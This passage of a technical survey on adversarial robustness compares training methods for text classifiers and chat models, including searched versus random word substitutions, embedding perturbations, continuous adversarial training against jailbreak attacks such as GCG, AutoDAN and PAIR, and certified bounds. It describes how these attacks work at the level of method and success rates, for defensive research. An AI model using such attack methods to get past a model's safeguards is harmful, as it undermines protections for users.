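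Ivgi and Berant describe the results as averages of three runs, but their appendix marks many as single runs because training took so long. On IMDB, this applies to every offline attack and every online method, including the 54.3% and the 78.9%. The random-variant results do come from three runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.1 points on IMDB. Online BFF's 25-point lead over offline BFF is much too large to be noise of that size, and the six-point lead of twelve random variants is probably real too. On BoolQ, random variants lead offline BFF by only 0.7 points, and on SST-2 they trail it by 0.4. On a cautious reading, random variants clearly beat offline search on one dataset and roughly matched it on the other two, with much less computation for long texts. Ivgi and Berant go further and call the usual practice of offline augmentation "misguided".

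SST-2 doesn't separate the methods well, and all those in the table score within about two points of each other on it. Twelve random draws cover about a third of an average sentence's variants, so a search can add little.

### Why random variants can beat an offline search

On all three datasets, training on one random variant per text gave lower robust accuracy than training on one example found by offline BFF, with 50.3% against 54.3% on IMDB and 52.2% against 62.3% on BoolQ. Random sampling needed four variants per text to overtake offline BFF on IMDB, and twelve on BoolQ.

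Training on more altered versions of each text helps because a robust model has to handle the whole perturbation set, and one version covers very little of it. Twelve variants of a long review, each with different words changed, include many more of the permitted substitutions. From these, the model can learn that "clever" and "ingenious" count equally in a film's favour wherever they appear, and apply this to combinations it never saw in training.

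An example found by search also loses some of its value when training starts again. Offline BFF uses up to 1,000 model runs to find a text that fools the old model. The new model starts from the same pretrained network but learns from different data, so it may have different weaknesses, and the altered text may not be hard for it. Random variants don't lose value this way because they aren't chosen to fool any particular model.

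Ivgi and Berant did not include offline BFF with several searched examples per text. That version might well beat the same number of random variants, but it would take even longer to prepare. Their comparison therefore shows which method gives more robustness for a given amount of computing time, but not whether random examples are as good as searched ones in equal numbers.

Yoo and Qi compared A2T's regenerated examples with roughly equal numbers of new texts from two methods that aren't designed to fool the classifier. These were back-translation, which translates a text into German and back, and an automatic rewriting method called SSMBA. They then ran A2T on 1,000 test texts. Against BERT on IMDB, its success rate was 42.9% after ordinary training, 33.1% after back-translation, 29.5% after SSMBA and 12.7% after A2T training. On SNLI, back-translation lowered the rate only from 53.3% to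 48.3% and SSMBA to 51.0%, while A2T training lowered it to 15.6%. The searched examples were much more effective, but the test favoured them because it used the same attack that had generated them. The rewriting methods also aren't limited to A2T's substitution set, so their texts are not equivalent to random draws from it.

### Why it helps to attack the current model

Suppose the old model mislabels the film-review sentence from the last section, "The plot is clever and the cast is superb", only when "ensemble" and "terrific" replace "cast" and "superb". Offline augmentation adds this version to the training data, and the new model learns to label it correctly. But the new model might fail when "ingenious" and "terrific" replace "clever" and "superb", and the training data contain no example of that. An online attack would look for the most damaging version under the new parameters and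 could add it to the next batch.

One of Ivgi and Berant's side experiments comes close to isolating this effect. They trained one model offline on the worst of 1,000 random variants of each text, and another online with the same sampling procedure. When BFF alone attacked the two models on IMDB, robust accuracy was 52.9% for the offline version and 68.5% for the online one. On BoolQ, the online version was only slightly better, at 60.1% against 59.4%. The BoolQ result is hard to interpret, because the main results give the online method 66.0% under BFF and TextFooler together, and adding a second attack can't raise robust accuracy. The two figures may come from different training runs, or one may be a mistake.

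The online model is also trained on a newly chosen variant of each text in each of the three epochs, whereas the offline model is trained on the same variant three times. Some of the gain may therefore come from variety rather than from updating the examples as the model changes. Variety is unlikely to explain the whole gain on IMDB, since training on twelve random variants per text provides more variety and still reached only 60.1%.

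A better search also seems to help more when examples are generated during training (online) than before it (offline). On IMDB, replacing TextFooler's search with BFF raised robust accuracy by 11.5 points online and 5.3 points offline. This fits the min-max objective, because a better search lets each online update train on examples closer to the true maximum loss. The size of the gain is less certain because BFF was also one of the two attacks in the test, although the model trained with online BFF also did best under a genetic attack.

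Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) also compared fixed and regenerated examples, in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*. They trained BERT to sort AG's News, a collection of short news items, into four topics. To generate examples quickly enough during training, they used the Geometry Attack. Like A2T-MLM, it uses gradients to pick which words to replace and takes substitutes from a masked language model, but it discards substitutes whose counter-fitted vectors are too far from the original word's. It then calculates which way to move the vector representing the whole text to increase the loss, chooses the substitute that moves the vector furthest in that direction, and repeats with another word.

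The computer can process many texts in parallel this way. The attack averaged 0.44 seconds per news item, compared with 2.48 for TextFooler, 5.37 for BAE and 6.29 for PWWS. One version of the training generated a single adversarial example for each text in advance. The other trained the model for one epoch on original texts, then for three epochs with new adversarial examples in every batch. The table shows attack success rates on test items that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

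| Training on AG's News | Geometry Attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 86.2% | 87.6% | 63.6% | 17.9% |
| Examples generated in advance | 55.3% | 59.4% | 42.0% | 16.5% |
| Examples generated in every batch | 20.7% | 25.1% | 26.1% | 10.7% |

Generating examples in every batch gave lower success rates for all four attacks, and accuracy on unaltered items was 94.4%, against 94.2% for the undefended model. This agrees with Ivgi and Berant's result, which used a different task and attack, but the comparison has the same weakness as theirs, because the online model saw up to three altered versions of each item and the other model saw one. The filter on substitutes was fairly loose, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, whereas A2T requires 0.8. That probably does less harm here than it would with film reviews, because a poor synonym rarely changes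 the topic of a news item.

### What the search costs

A rough calculation explains most of the slowdown in Ivgi and Berant's table. Updating a model on one text takes about as much computation as running it three times, because working out the gradients takes roughly twice as long as producing the output. Three epochs of ordinary training therefore take the equivalent of about nine runs per text. An offline attack can add 1,000 runs per text, bringing the total to about 110 times the original computation. An online attack can add 1,000 runs per text in each epoch, bringing it to about 330 times. The measured slowdowns for BFF on IMDB are lower, at 60 times offline and 271 times online, partly because the search stops as soon as it succeeds. Online random sampling always uses all 1,000 runs, so on long texts it is about as slow as online BFF. It is also less effective.

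The slowdown depends on the attack as well as on when the examples are generated. On IMDB, online TextFooler took about as long to train as offline BFF (58 times the baseline, compared with 60 for BFF) and reached 67.4% robust accuracy instead of 54.3%. On BoolQ it took less than half as long and scored three points higher. Most of these figures come from single runs, but they suggest that a developer with limited computing time does better to run a fast attack repeatedly during training than a slow one once beforehand. If that is still too slow, four to eight random variants per text give a large part of the benefit in less than ten times the ordinary training time.

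A2T saves time by using a faster attack on fewer texts. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews, so each adversarial epoch needed 4,000 successful attacks. They measured a 42.9% success rate against an ordinarily trained BERT, which means attacking about 9,300 reviews. They also measured six seconds per review, so the attacks would take roughly 15 hours on the same hardware before the first adversarial epoch could start. Yoo and Qi split the attack across several GPUs when these were available.

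Yoo and Qi concluded that a small share of adversarial examples is enough and makes training faster. They varied the target share from 0 to 100%, and the 20% setting produced the most robust model. They tested this only with BERT on the IMDB dataset.

The loop may explain part of this finding. It skips failed attacks, so it can't collect more adversarial examples than there are texts on which the attack succeeds. A2T's success rate on test reviews fell to 12.7% by the end of training. If the training reviews were about as hard to attack, the loop couldn't have met even the 20% target in the last epoch, so a target of 100% would have made a difference only earlier in training. Ivgi and Berant's online loop does not have this limit, because it trains on the most damaging variant even when the model still labels it correctly.

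### Later work

All these comparisons used BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019 and are small by current standards. Offline augmentation is still in use. For example, in *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) added generated adversarial texts to the training data of five Bangla sentiment classifiers. Combining examples from all the attacks in the study lowered each attack's success rate.

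*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) covers newer models, including the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, on tasks such as spam detection. Each round of adversarial training attacks a random subset of the training data, adds the results to a pool and trains the model again, so training includes both old and new adversarial examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same level. Regenerating examples therefore works on newer models too, although these attacks search over tokens rather than lists of synonyms.

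Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) offer a closer parallel to the comparison between random and searched examples in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied three kinds of text-scoring model: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate a chat model's answers. During training, they made one altered version of each text in every batch and penalised the model if the altered version scored higher than the original. The alterations were simple edits in one condition, such as swapping letters or deleting words, and token swaps chosen with gradients in another, as in HotFlip.

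Tamber and colleagues compared the two with an attack that neither condition used in training. The attack replaces words with a masked language model's suggestions. They counted the edits, up to a limit of 512, needed to make an irrelevant passage rank first or a rejected answer outscore the preferred one.

| Model | No adversarial training | Trained on simple edits | Trained on gradient-guided swaps |
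|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 33.9 | 38.5 | 35.2 |
| Reranker | 87.6 | 115 | 111 |
| Reward model | 48.6 | 71.4 | 76.2 |

The simple edits did slightly better on two models and slightly worse on the third. Both kinds of training made the attack more difficult, but it still succeeded in at least 90% of cases within the 512 edits. The result fits Ivgi and Berant's finding that alterations that take little compute can compete with ones found by search. However, the two conditions differ in their perturbation sets as well as in their use of gradients, and a single gradient-guided edit is a much weaker search than BFF, so the result does not directly replicate theirs.

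## Perturbing word vectors instead of words

Developers can avoid the slow search for word substitutions by altering the vectors that represent the words. Vectors vary continuously, so an attack can follow the gradient of the loss, as attacks on images do, and needs only a few runs of the model. But the altered vectors usually don't correspond to any real text, and a model that withstands them may still fail on real substitutions.

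### Gradient steps inside a ball

An embedding perturbation adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token. The usual limit is on length: no $\delta_i$ may be longer than a radius $\varepsilon$, so each token's vector can move anywhere inside a ball around its original position. The training objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, e(x)+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

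where $e(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the text $x$. To approximate the inner maximum, the attack uses projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and colleagues used for images:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings.
2. Move each vector a short step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a vector has left its ball, pull it back to the edge.
4. Repeat a few times, then update the model's parameters on the altered vectors, with the original label.

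Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, "superb" is at (0, 0), and the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). With a step length of 0.5 and a radius of 1, the vector moves to (0.3, 0.4) and then to (0.6, 0.8), which is on the edge of the ball. A third step would take it to (0.9, 1.2), so the attack pulls it back to (0.6, 0.8).

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) brought the method to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, aiming to improve ordinary accuracy. A word's simplest numerical form is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the word's own position and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Small changes to many of those entries make little sense, so Miyato and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of a recurrent network instead. They reported that the model overfitted less and learned better word embeddings.

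Zhu, Cheng and colleagues adapted the idea to large pretrained models in *FreeLB* (2019), again to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than security. An attack with several gradient steps produces an altered version of the input at each step. FreeLB trains on all of these versions, using no more computation than training on the last one alone.

### What the ball contains

Whether this training helps against real substitutions depends on where the other words are. In this example, "terrific" is at (3, 1.5) and "awful" is at (0.9, 1.2). These positions are invented, but ordinary word vectors often put antonyms close together.

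| Region around "superb" | Contains "terrific" | Contains "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | No | No |
| Ball of radius 3.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Straight line from "superb" to "terrific" | Yes | No |
| Smallest upright rectangle around "superb" and "terrific" | Yes | Yes |

The ball of radius 1 contains no other word. A model could give the right label everywhere inside it and still fail on the synonym "terrific", which is about 3.35 away. Any ball large enough to include "terrific" also includes the antonym "awful", which is only 1.5 away. The attack can then land on "awful", and the model learns to label an awful performance positive.

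If the model keeps its label throughout a large ball, it also keeps it for every single-token substitute inside. The reverse doesn't hold, because nearly all the points in the ball match no word. A model can fail at one of those points and still be right on every real text, so some of the training goes to inputs that nobody can type.

Training on small balls can still help, because it makes the model's output change more slowly as a word's vector moves. Suppose the model scores a word with vector $v$ as $w\cdot v$. Moving $v$ by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$, so training against such moves favours a shorter $w$. With $\|w\|=1$, replacing "superb" with "terrific" could change the score by up to 3.35, but with $\|w\|=0.3$ the limit is about 1. However, the shorter $w$ also limits the score difference between "superb" and "awful" to 0.45, which makes them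 harder to tell apart. A deep network also isn't linear, so its output may change slowly inside the ball and quickly just outside it.

Real substitutions also move a few vectors a long way, whereas an embedding perturbation can move every vector in a text a little. Embedding perturbations keep the number of tokens fixed, but a synonym may split into more or fewer tokens than the word it replaces.

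### FreeLB against word substitutions

Ivgi and Berant also included FreeLB in their comparison of training methods. The table shows FreeLB's robust accuracy beside two of the results given earlier, with training time in brackets.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 80.5% (×1) | 41.2% (×1) | 50.0% (×1) |
| FreeLB | 82.1% (×1.8) | 62.5% (×1.8) | 55.8% (×3.9) |
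| Online BFF | 85.3% (×21.1) | 78.9% (×270.7) | 68.7% (×215.9) |

On IMDB, FreeLB gained more than half as much robustness as online BFF and took less than a hundredth of the training time. It also slightly outperformed training on eight random variants per text, which took more than four times as long. On SST-2 and BoolQ, FreeLB gained only about a third as much as online BFF. Training on one random variant per text did better than FreeLB on SST-2 in about the same time, and training on four did better on BoolQ but took somewhat longer. As its designers intended, FreeLB also raised accuracy on unaltered texts, by between half a point and one point on all three datasets.

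Elsewhere in the same paper, Ivgi and Berant write that training of this kind has not improved robust accuracy. That may fairly describe earlier work, but their own IMDB result contradicts it.

Some researchers have tried to keep using gradients, which take little compute, while training on real tokens. Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, compute a perturbation from the classifier's gradient and pass it to a masked language model that uses the same embeddings. The masked model fills hidden positions with actual words, and the classifier trains on the result. Their classifier averaged 80.1% on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of texts altered by 14 kinds of attack, against 45.7% for the best earlier training method they list. They attribute the improvement to closing the gap between vectors and tokens. The comparison can't establish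 this, because they took the earlier methods' scores from other papers and built their own system on DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained model they chose partly because they expected it to be more robust.

### Continuous adversarial training for chat models

Perturbing vectors saves much more computation when training chat models. GCG, a standard attack, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, trying hundreds of candidates at each step. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on perturbed vectors would resist attacks made of real text in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). They called their method continuous adversarial training, or CAT.

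The training data pair each harmful request $x$ with a safe answer $y$, always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. The attack takes ten gradient steps on the request's embeddings to make $\hat{y}$ more likely. Training then minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid e(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

averaged over the data, with a weight on each term. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. In the third, $x_u$ is an ordinary request and $y_u$ a helpful answer to it, which discourages the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues stop rewarding the first two terms once they pass a cut-off, because the second tended to dominate training and produce models that refused harmless requests.

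They tested the models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chat models. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The table shows attack success rates before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B) | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
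| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Training on vectors clearly helped against GCG, even though GCG adds new tokens and CAT only moves the vectors of existing ones. The results for PAIR are much less consistent. After CAT, PAIR succeeded as often as before against Phi-3-mini and on more than three quarters of requests against Mistral-7B. PAIR rewrites the whole request, which is less like a small movement of the original vectors than adding a suffix is. This may partly explain the weaker results, but it can't be the full explanation because CAT worked well against PAIR on Zephyr. With only 40 requests, one success changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

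Fine-tuning on refusals alone might have produced the gain. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues used CAPO, a variant of CAT that trains the model to prefer the safe answer over the harmful one and needs no ordinary requests. Without the perturbations, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 points on Gemma and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request in each case. With them, the rate fell from 70% to 17.5% on Gemma and from 25% to zero on Phi-3-mini. The perturbations therefore seem to account for nearly all of the improvement. A version with one gradient step instead of ten lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, so even a crude search inside the ball may be enough.

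Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, can substitute for GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to just four data points, all from versions of Gemma, so the correlation is weak support for a general rule.

CAT needs 20 forward and backward passes through the model for each adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. Over a full training run, the totals are about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. R2D2's total is higher partly because it uses larger batches and trains for longer.

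### A repeat on six models

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) later trained six models with CAT and tested them with six attacks on 100 harmful requests, trying each attack prompt five times. The attack success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. The table gives the results for two of the attacks, and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older OpenAI model.

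| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma (2B) | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

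PAIR did much worse against Mistral-7B here than in the original study, but this Mistral had become far less useful. A model that answers ordinary requests badly will often fail to give a usable answer to a harmful one, even if it has not learned to recognise harm. Qwen2.5 and Llama-2, which kept most of their usefulness, were the two models that GCG still fooled most often. Some of the measured robustness therefore probably comes from general damage to the models. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported smaller losses of usefulness. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation quality out of ten, Mistral fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Zephyr from 7.28 to 5.51.

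Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why training on vectors helps. They analyse a simplified transformer without the usual non-linear steps. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the answer to one more. In training, an adversary moves the examples' embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. In testing, an attacker changes the last $M$ inputs directly, by up to $\rho$ each. They prove that the error under attack is at most

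$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ increases the denominator and lowers the limit. If all the singular values equal $\sigma$, the fraction shrinks in proportion to $1/(1+(\varepsilon/\sigma)^4)$. A radius of half $\sigma$ lowers it by only 6%, while a radius equal to $\sigma$ halves it. The effect of the radius therefore depends on its size relative to the embeddings. In practice, Xhonneux and colleagues also set $\varepsilon$ relative to the average length of a model's token vectors.

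The theorem explains less about chat models than Fu and Wang claim. It assumes an attacker who adds small real-valued changes to the inputs, so the proof compares two kinds of continuous perturbation and doesn't cover token substitutions. It also gives only an upper bound on the error. That bound depends on the embedding matrix, which is learned during training, so changing $\varepsilon$ may also change the matrix's singular values.

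Fu and Wang then added a penalty that pushes the singular values closer together. On Vicuna, the new version raised the share of preferred answers from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. But they also cut the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could preserve usefulness by itself. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 produced no clear trend in either robustness or usefulness.

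### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Instead of altering the embeddings, it runs the text through the first few layers and adds the perturbation to the resulting hidden vectors:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the part of the network before the chosen layer, and $g_\theta$ is the part after it. The hidden vectors at this layer combine information from many words, so a small change to them might correspond to a different reading of the whole sentence, which could take many word substitutions to produce. Perturbing them also widens the gap between vectors and text, because there may be no text that produces the altered vectors.

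Casper and colleagues proposed the method in 2024. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, Casper's group used untargeted attacks, which raise the ordinary loss instead of aiming at a particular harmful answer. In some cases, the training made language models more likely to forget triggers planted in their training data. Later studies tested both CAT and latent training against many more attacks. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combined embedding perturbations with adversarial prompts.

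### Fitting the region to the substitutes

A ball has the same shape around every word, whatever the word's synonyms are. When a list of substitutes is available, the region can be built from that list instead. The smallest convex region containing the substitutes' vectors is their convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of two words, such as "superb" and "terrific", is the line segment between their vectors, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. In the invented example, the segment reaches "terrific" without including "awful", which no ball could do.

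Dong, Luu and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers this way. Their attack adjusts the weights in the average by gradient steps, so it is as fast as an embedding attack. The halfway point between "superb" and "terrific" matches no word, so they added a penalty that favours putting nearly all the weight on a single substitute. The attack covers the whole substitution set in principle, but because it is a search, it can miss the worst point in the hull.

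The boxes that Jia and colleagues use for their lower bound on accuracy are looser than a hull, but they are defined by only the lowest and highest value in each dimension. In the example, the box runs from 0 to 3 in one direction and from 0 to 1.5 in the other, so it includes "awful" again. To reduce this problem, Jia and colleagues pass the word vectors through an extra layer, learned during training, that can rearrange them so that a box fits closely around each group of substitutes.

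### Interval bound propagation

Boxes are useful because interval bound propagation can track them through a network. It starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value, ending with the loss.

A simple example is a model that represents each word as one number. An attacker may replace "clever" (1.0) with "ingenious" (0.4), and "superb" (2.3) with "terrific" (1.6). The model adds the two words' numbers, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. It then doubles the result and subtracts 1 to get a score, and a score above zero means "positive".

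| Step | Original text | Range over all substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Second word | 2.3 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Sum | 3.3 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Subtract 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Replace negatives with 0 | 2.3 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Double and subtract 1 | 3.6 | 1.0 to 3.6 |

The lowest possible score is 1.0, so the model labels all four versions positive. The sigmoid function turns a score of 1.0 into a probability of about 73%, so the loss is at most about 0.31 for every version. Testing the four versions one at a time would be just as easy, but with 100 replaceable words there would be about $10^{30}$ versions, and the calculation would still need only 100 starting ranges.

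Other operations have their own rules. The product of two ranges is lowest and highest at their endpoints, so the computer multiplies each endpoint of one range by each endpoint of the other and keeps the lowest and highest of the four results. Multiplying the range −1 to 2 by the range −3 to 1 gives −6 to 3. Jia and colleagues worked out the rules for multiplication and for softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. With these rules, they could handle recurrent networks and simple attention as well as averages of word vectors.

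The upper bound on the loss can also serve as the training target. If $u(x,y)$ is that bound, Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,u(x,y)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the balance between ordinary and worst-case loss. They begin with $\kappa=0$ and with each box shrunk to the original word, then enlarge the boxes to full size and raise $\kappa$ as training proceeds, because earlier work had found the objective easier to optimise that way. Unlike an attack, which underestimates the worst loss when it misses something, the bound can only overestimate it. Training against the bound also makes it tighter, since the model learns parameters for which the ranges stay narrow.

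On IMDB, models trained this way reached 75% accuracy on reviews with adversarially chosen substitutions, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for data augmentation. On SNLI, the figures were 75%, 41% and 71%. Data augmentation came much closer on SNLI, probably because the attacker could change only one short sentence, so random variants covered more of the possibilities. The IMDB result isn't comparable with the 78.9% for online BFF, because the two studies used different models and different limits on the attacker. Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word that had a listed substitute, while Ivgi and Berant capped changes at 10% of the words.

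### What a certificate covers

If the range for the score lies entirely on the correct side of zero, the model has a certificate that no combination of the listed substitutes changes the text's label, whatever search method an attacker uses. Jia and colleagues obtained certificates for a large share of their test examples.

The certificate applies to one text and one list. It doesn't cover a synonym missing from the list, a typing error, an added sentence or a paraphrase. The list also has to be fixed in advance. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues updates the permitted substitutes after every change, so one swap can allow or rule out another, and Jia and colleagues had to alter its rules to get a well-defined set of substitutes. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the substitutes are good. If "unconvincing" is on the list for "compelling", the certified model will give a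 review the same label before and after that swap, and one of the two labels will be wrong.

The ranges also get wider as networks get deeper, because the method treats each value as varying independently of the others. Suppose two units both hold the value for "superb", which ranges from 1.6 to 2.3, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the highest value from the lowest and the lowest from the highest, which gives a range from −0.7 to 0.7. The next layer starts from this range and can widen it further.

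Attention adds to the problem because its weights must add up to 1, but each weight gets a separate range. If two words each have an attention score between 0 and 1, either can have a weight of up to 0.73, when its own score is 1 and the other's is 0. The separate ranges allow both words to have that weight at once, which is impossible. A transformer such as BERT repeats this calculation in every layer and multiplies the weights by other values that have ranges of their own. By the last layer, the range for the score can include both labels even if no real substitution changes the answer. Ivgi and Berant excluded certified training from their 2021 comparison for this reason.

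## What an unseen attack is, and how well trained classifiers resist one

A certificate covers one list of substitutes, and adversarial training trains a model against one attack. Papers often add that a trained model "generalises to unseen attacks". That phrase can mean at least four things, and a model can improve a great deal in one sense and hardly at all in another.

### Four kinds of unseen attack

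Suppose a developer trains a review classifier on variants of "The plot is clever and the cast is superb", using a greedy search over a fixed list of synonyms. A later attack could differ in any of these ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The search method | The plot is clever and the ensemble is terrific |
| The substitution set | The plot is canny and the cast is superb |
| The kind of change | The plot is clevver and the csat is superb |
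| The author | I came to sneer at this cast and left a fan |

In the first row, every new word is on the developer's list, but a greedy search may never reach this combination. The perturbation set is the same as in training, so the min-max objective covers this case if training came close to the true maximum. In the second row, "canny" is not on the list because the new attack takes its substitutes from another source or filters them less strictly. In the third row, the attack misspells words, replaces letters with look-alikes or rewrites the whole sentence instead of swapping in synonyms. In the fourth row, a person writes a text to fool the model, and no program defines which texts are allowed.

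### When one success is enough

Researchers usually test a trained model with several attacks and report a success rate for each. A real attacker can try them all and needs only one to work. The worst-over-attacks success rate allows for this. It is the share of test inputs on which at least one attack in a suite succeeds:

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{a\in A}\; s_a(x_i)$$

Here $A$ is the suite of attacks, $n$ is the number of test inputs, and $s_a(x_i)$ is 1 if attack $a$ makes the model fail on input $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives invented results for ten texts.

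| Attack | Texts on which it succeeds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New search | 1, 2 | 20% |
| New substitutes | 2, 3 | 20% |
| Typos | 4, 5 | 20% |
| Paraphrase | 6, 7 | 20% |
| At least one of the four | 1 to 7 | 70% |

Each attack has a low success rate on its own, and so the average is low too, but together they fool the model on seven texts out of ten. The combined rate can't be lower than the highest single rate or higher than the sum of them all. Its exact value depends on how often the attacks succeed on the same texts, which can't be worked out from their separate success rates.

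Ivgi and Berant measured something close to this when they counted a text as robust only if both TextFooler and BFF failed on it. Adding TextFooler to BFF lowered the robust accuracy of an ordinary IMDB classifier by almost nine points. After online BFF training, the drop was only 0.1 points, from 79.0% to 78.9%. If both figures describe the same trained model, TextFooler found almost nothing that BFF had missed. But the two attacks share a perturbation set, so this result covers only the first kind of unseen attack.

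### A new search over the same substitutes

Ivgi and Berant also tested each trained model against four search methods separately. Every search used the same permitted substitutions and could run the model up to 2,000 times per text. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews, counting any review the model gets wrong before the attack as a failure.

| Training | Random search | TextFooler | BFF | Genetic |
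|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Offline, worst of 1,000 random variants | 74.8% | 74.7% | 52.9% | 59.1% |
| Offline, TextFooler | 67.7% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Offline, BFF | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| Online, worst of 1,000 random variants | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Online, TextFooler | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Online, BFF | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

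Compared with ordinary training, offline TextFooler training raised robust accuracy by 7.3 points against TextFooler but by only 2.6 points against BFF and the genetic attack. Against random search, which is about the simplest attack there is, it lowered robust accuracy by 5.4 points. A test with TextFooler alone would have shown a clear improvement and missed this loss.

The loss against random search didn't recur on BoolQ. There, offline TextFooler training raised robust accuracy from 67.7% to 75.0% under TextFooler, and by more under each of the three unseen searches: from 62.1% to 71.0% under random search, from 50.2% to 61.5% under BFF and from 52.0% to 63.4% under the genetic attack. So training against one search can weaken a model against another, but this evidence doesn't suggest that it usually does.

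Online training did better on IMDB. With TextFooler as the training attack, robust accuracy rose by 14.0 points against TextFooler and by nearly 20 against BFF and the genetic attack, although the model had more room to improve against those two. Online BFF training gave the best or joint best result against all four searches. Ivgi and Berant included the genetic attack because they expected its successes to be unrelated to those of the other two, so the 27.8-point gain against it is fairly convincing.

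Adversarially trained classifiers have a good record against this kind of unseen attack, at least when the developer keeps generating examples as the model changes. Certificates like those of Jia and colleagues guarantee that no search within the substitution list can succeed, but neither adversarial training nor certification covers words outside the list. Ivgi and Berant left to future work whether robustness carries over to other substitution sets.

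### New substitutes

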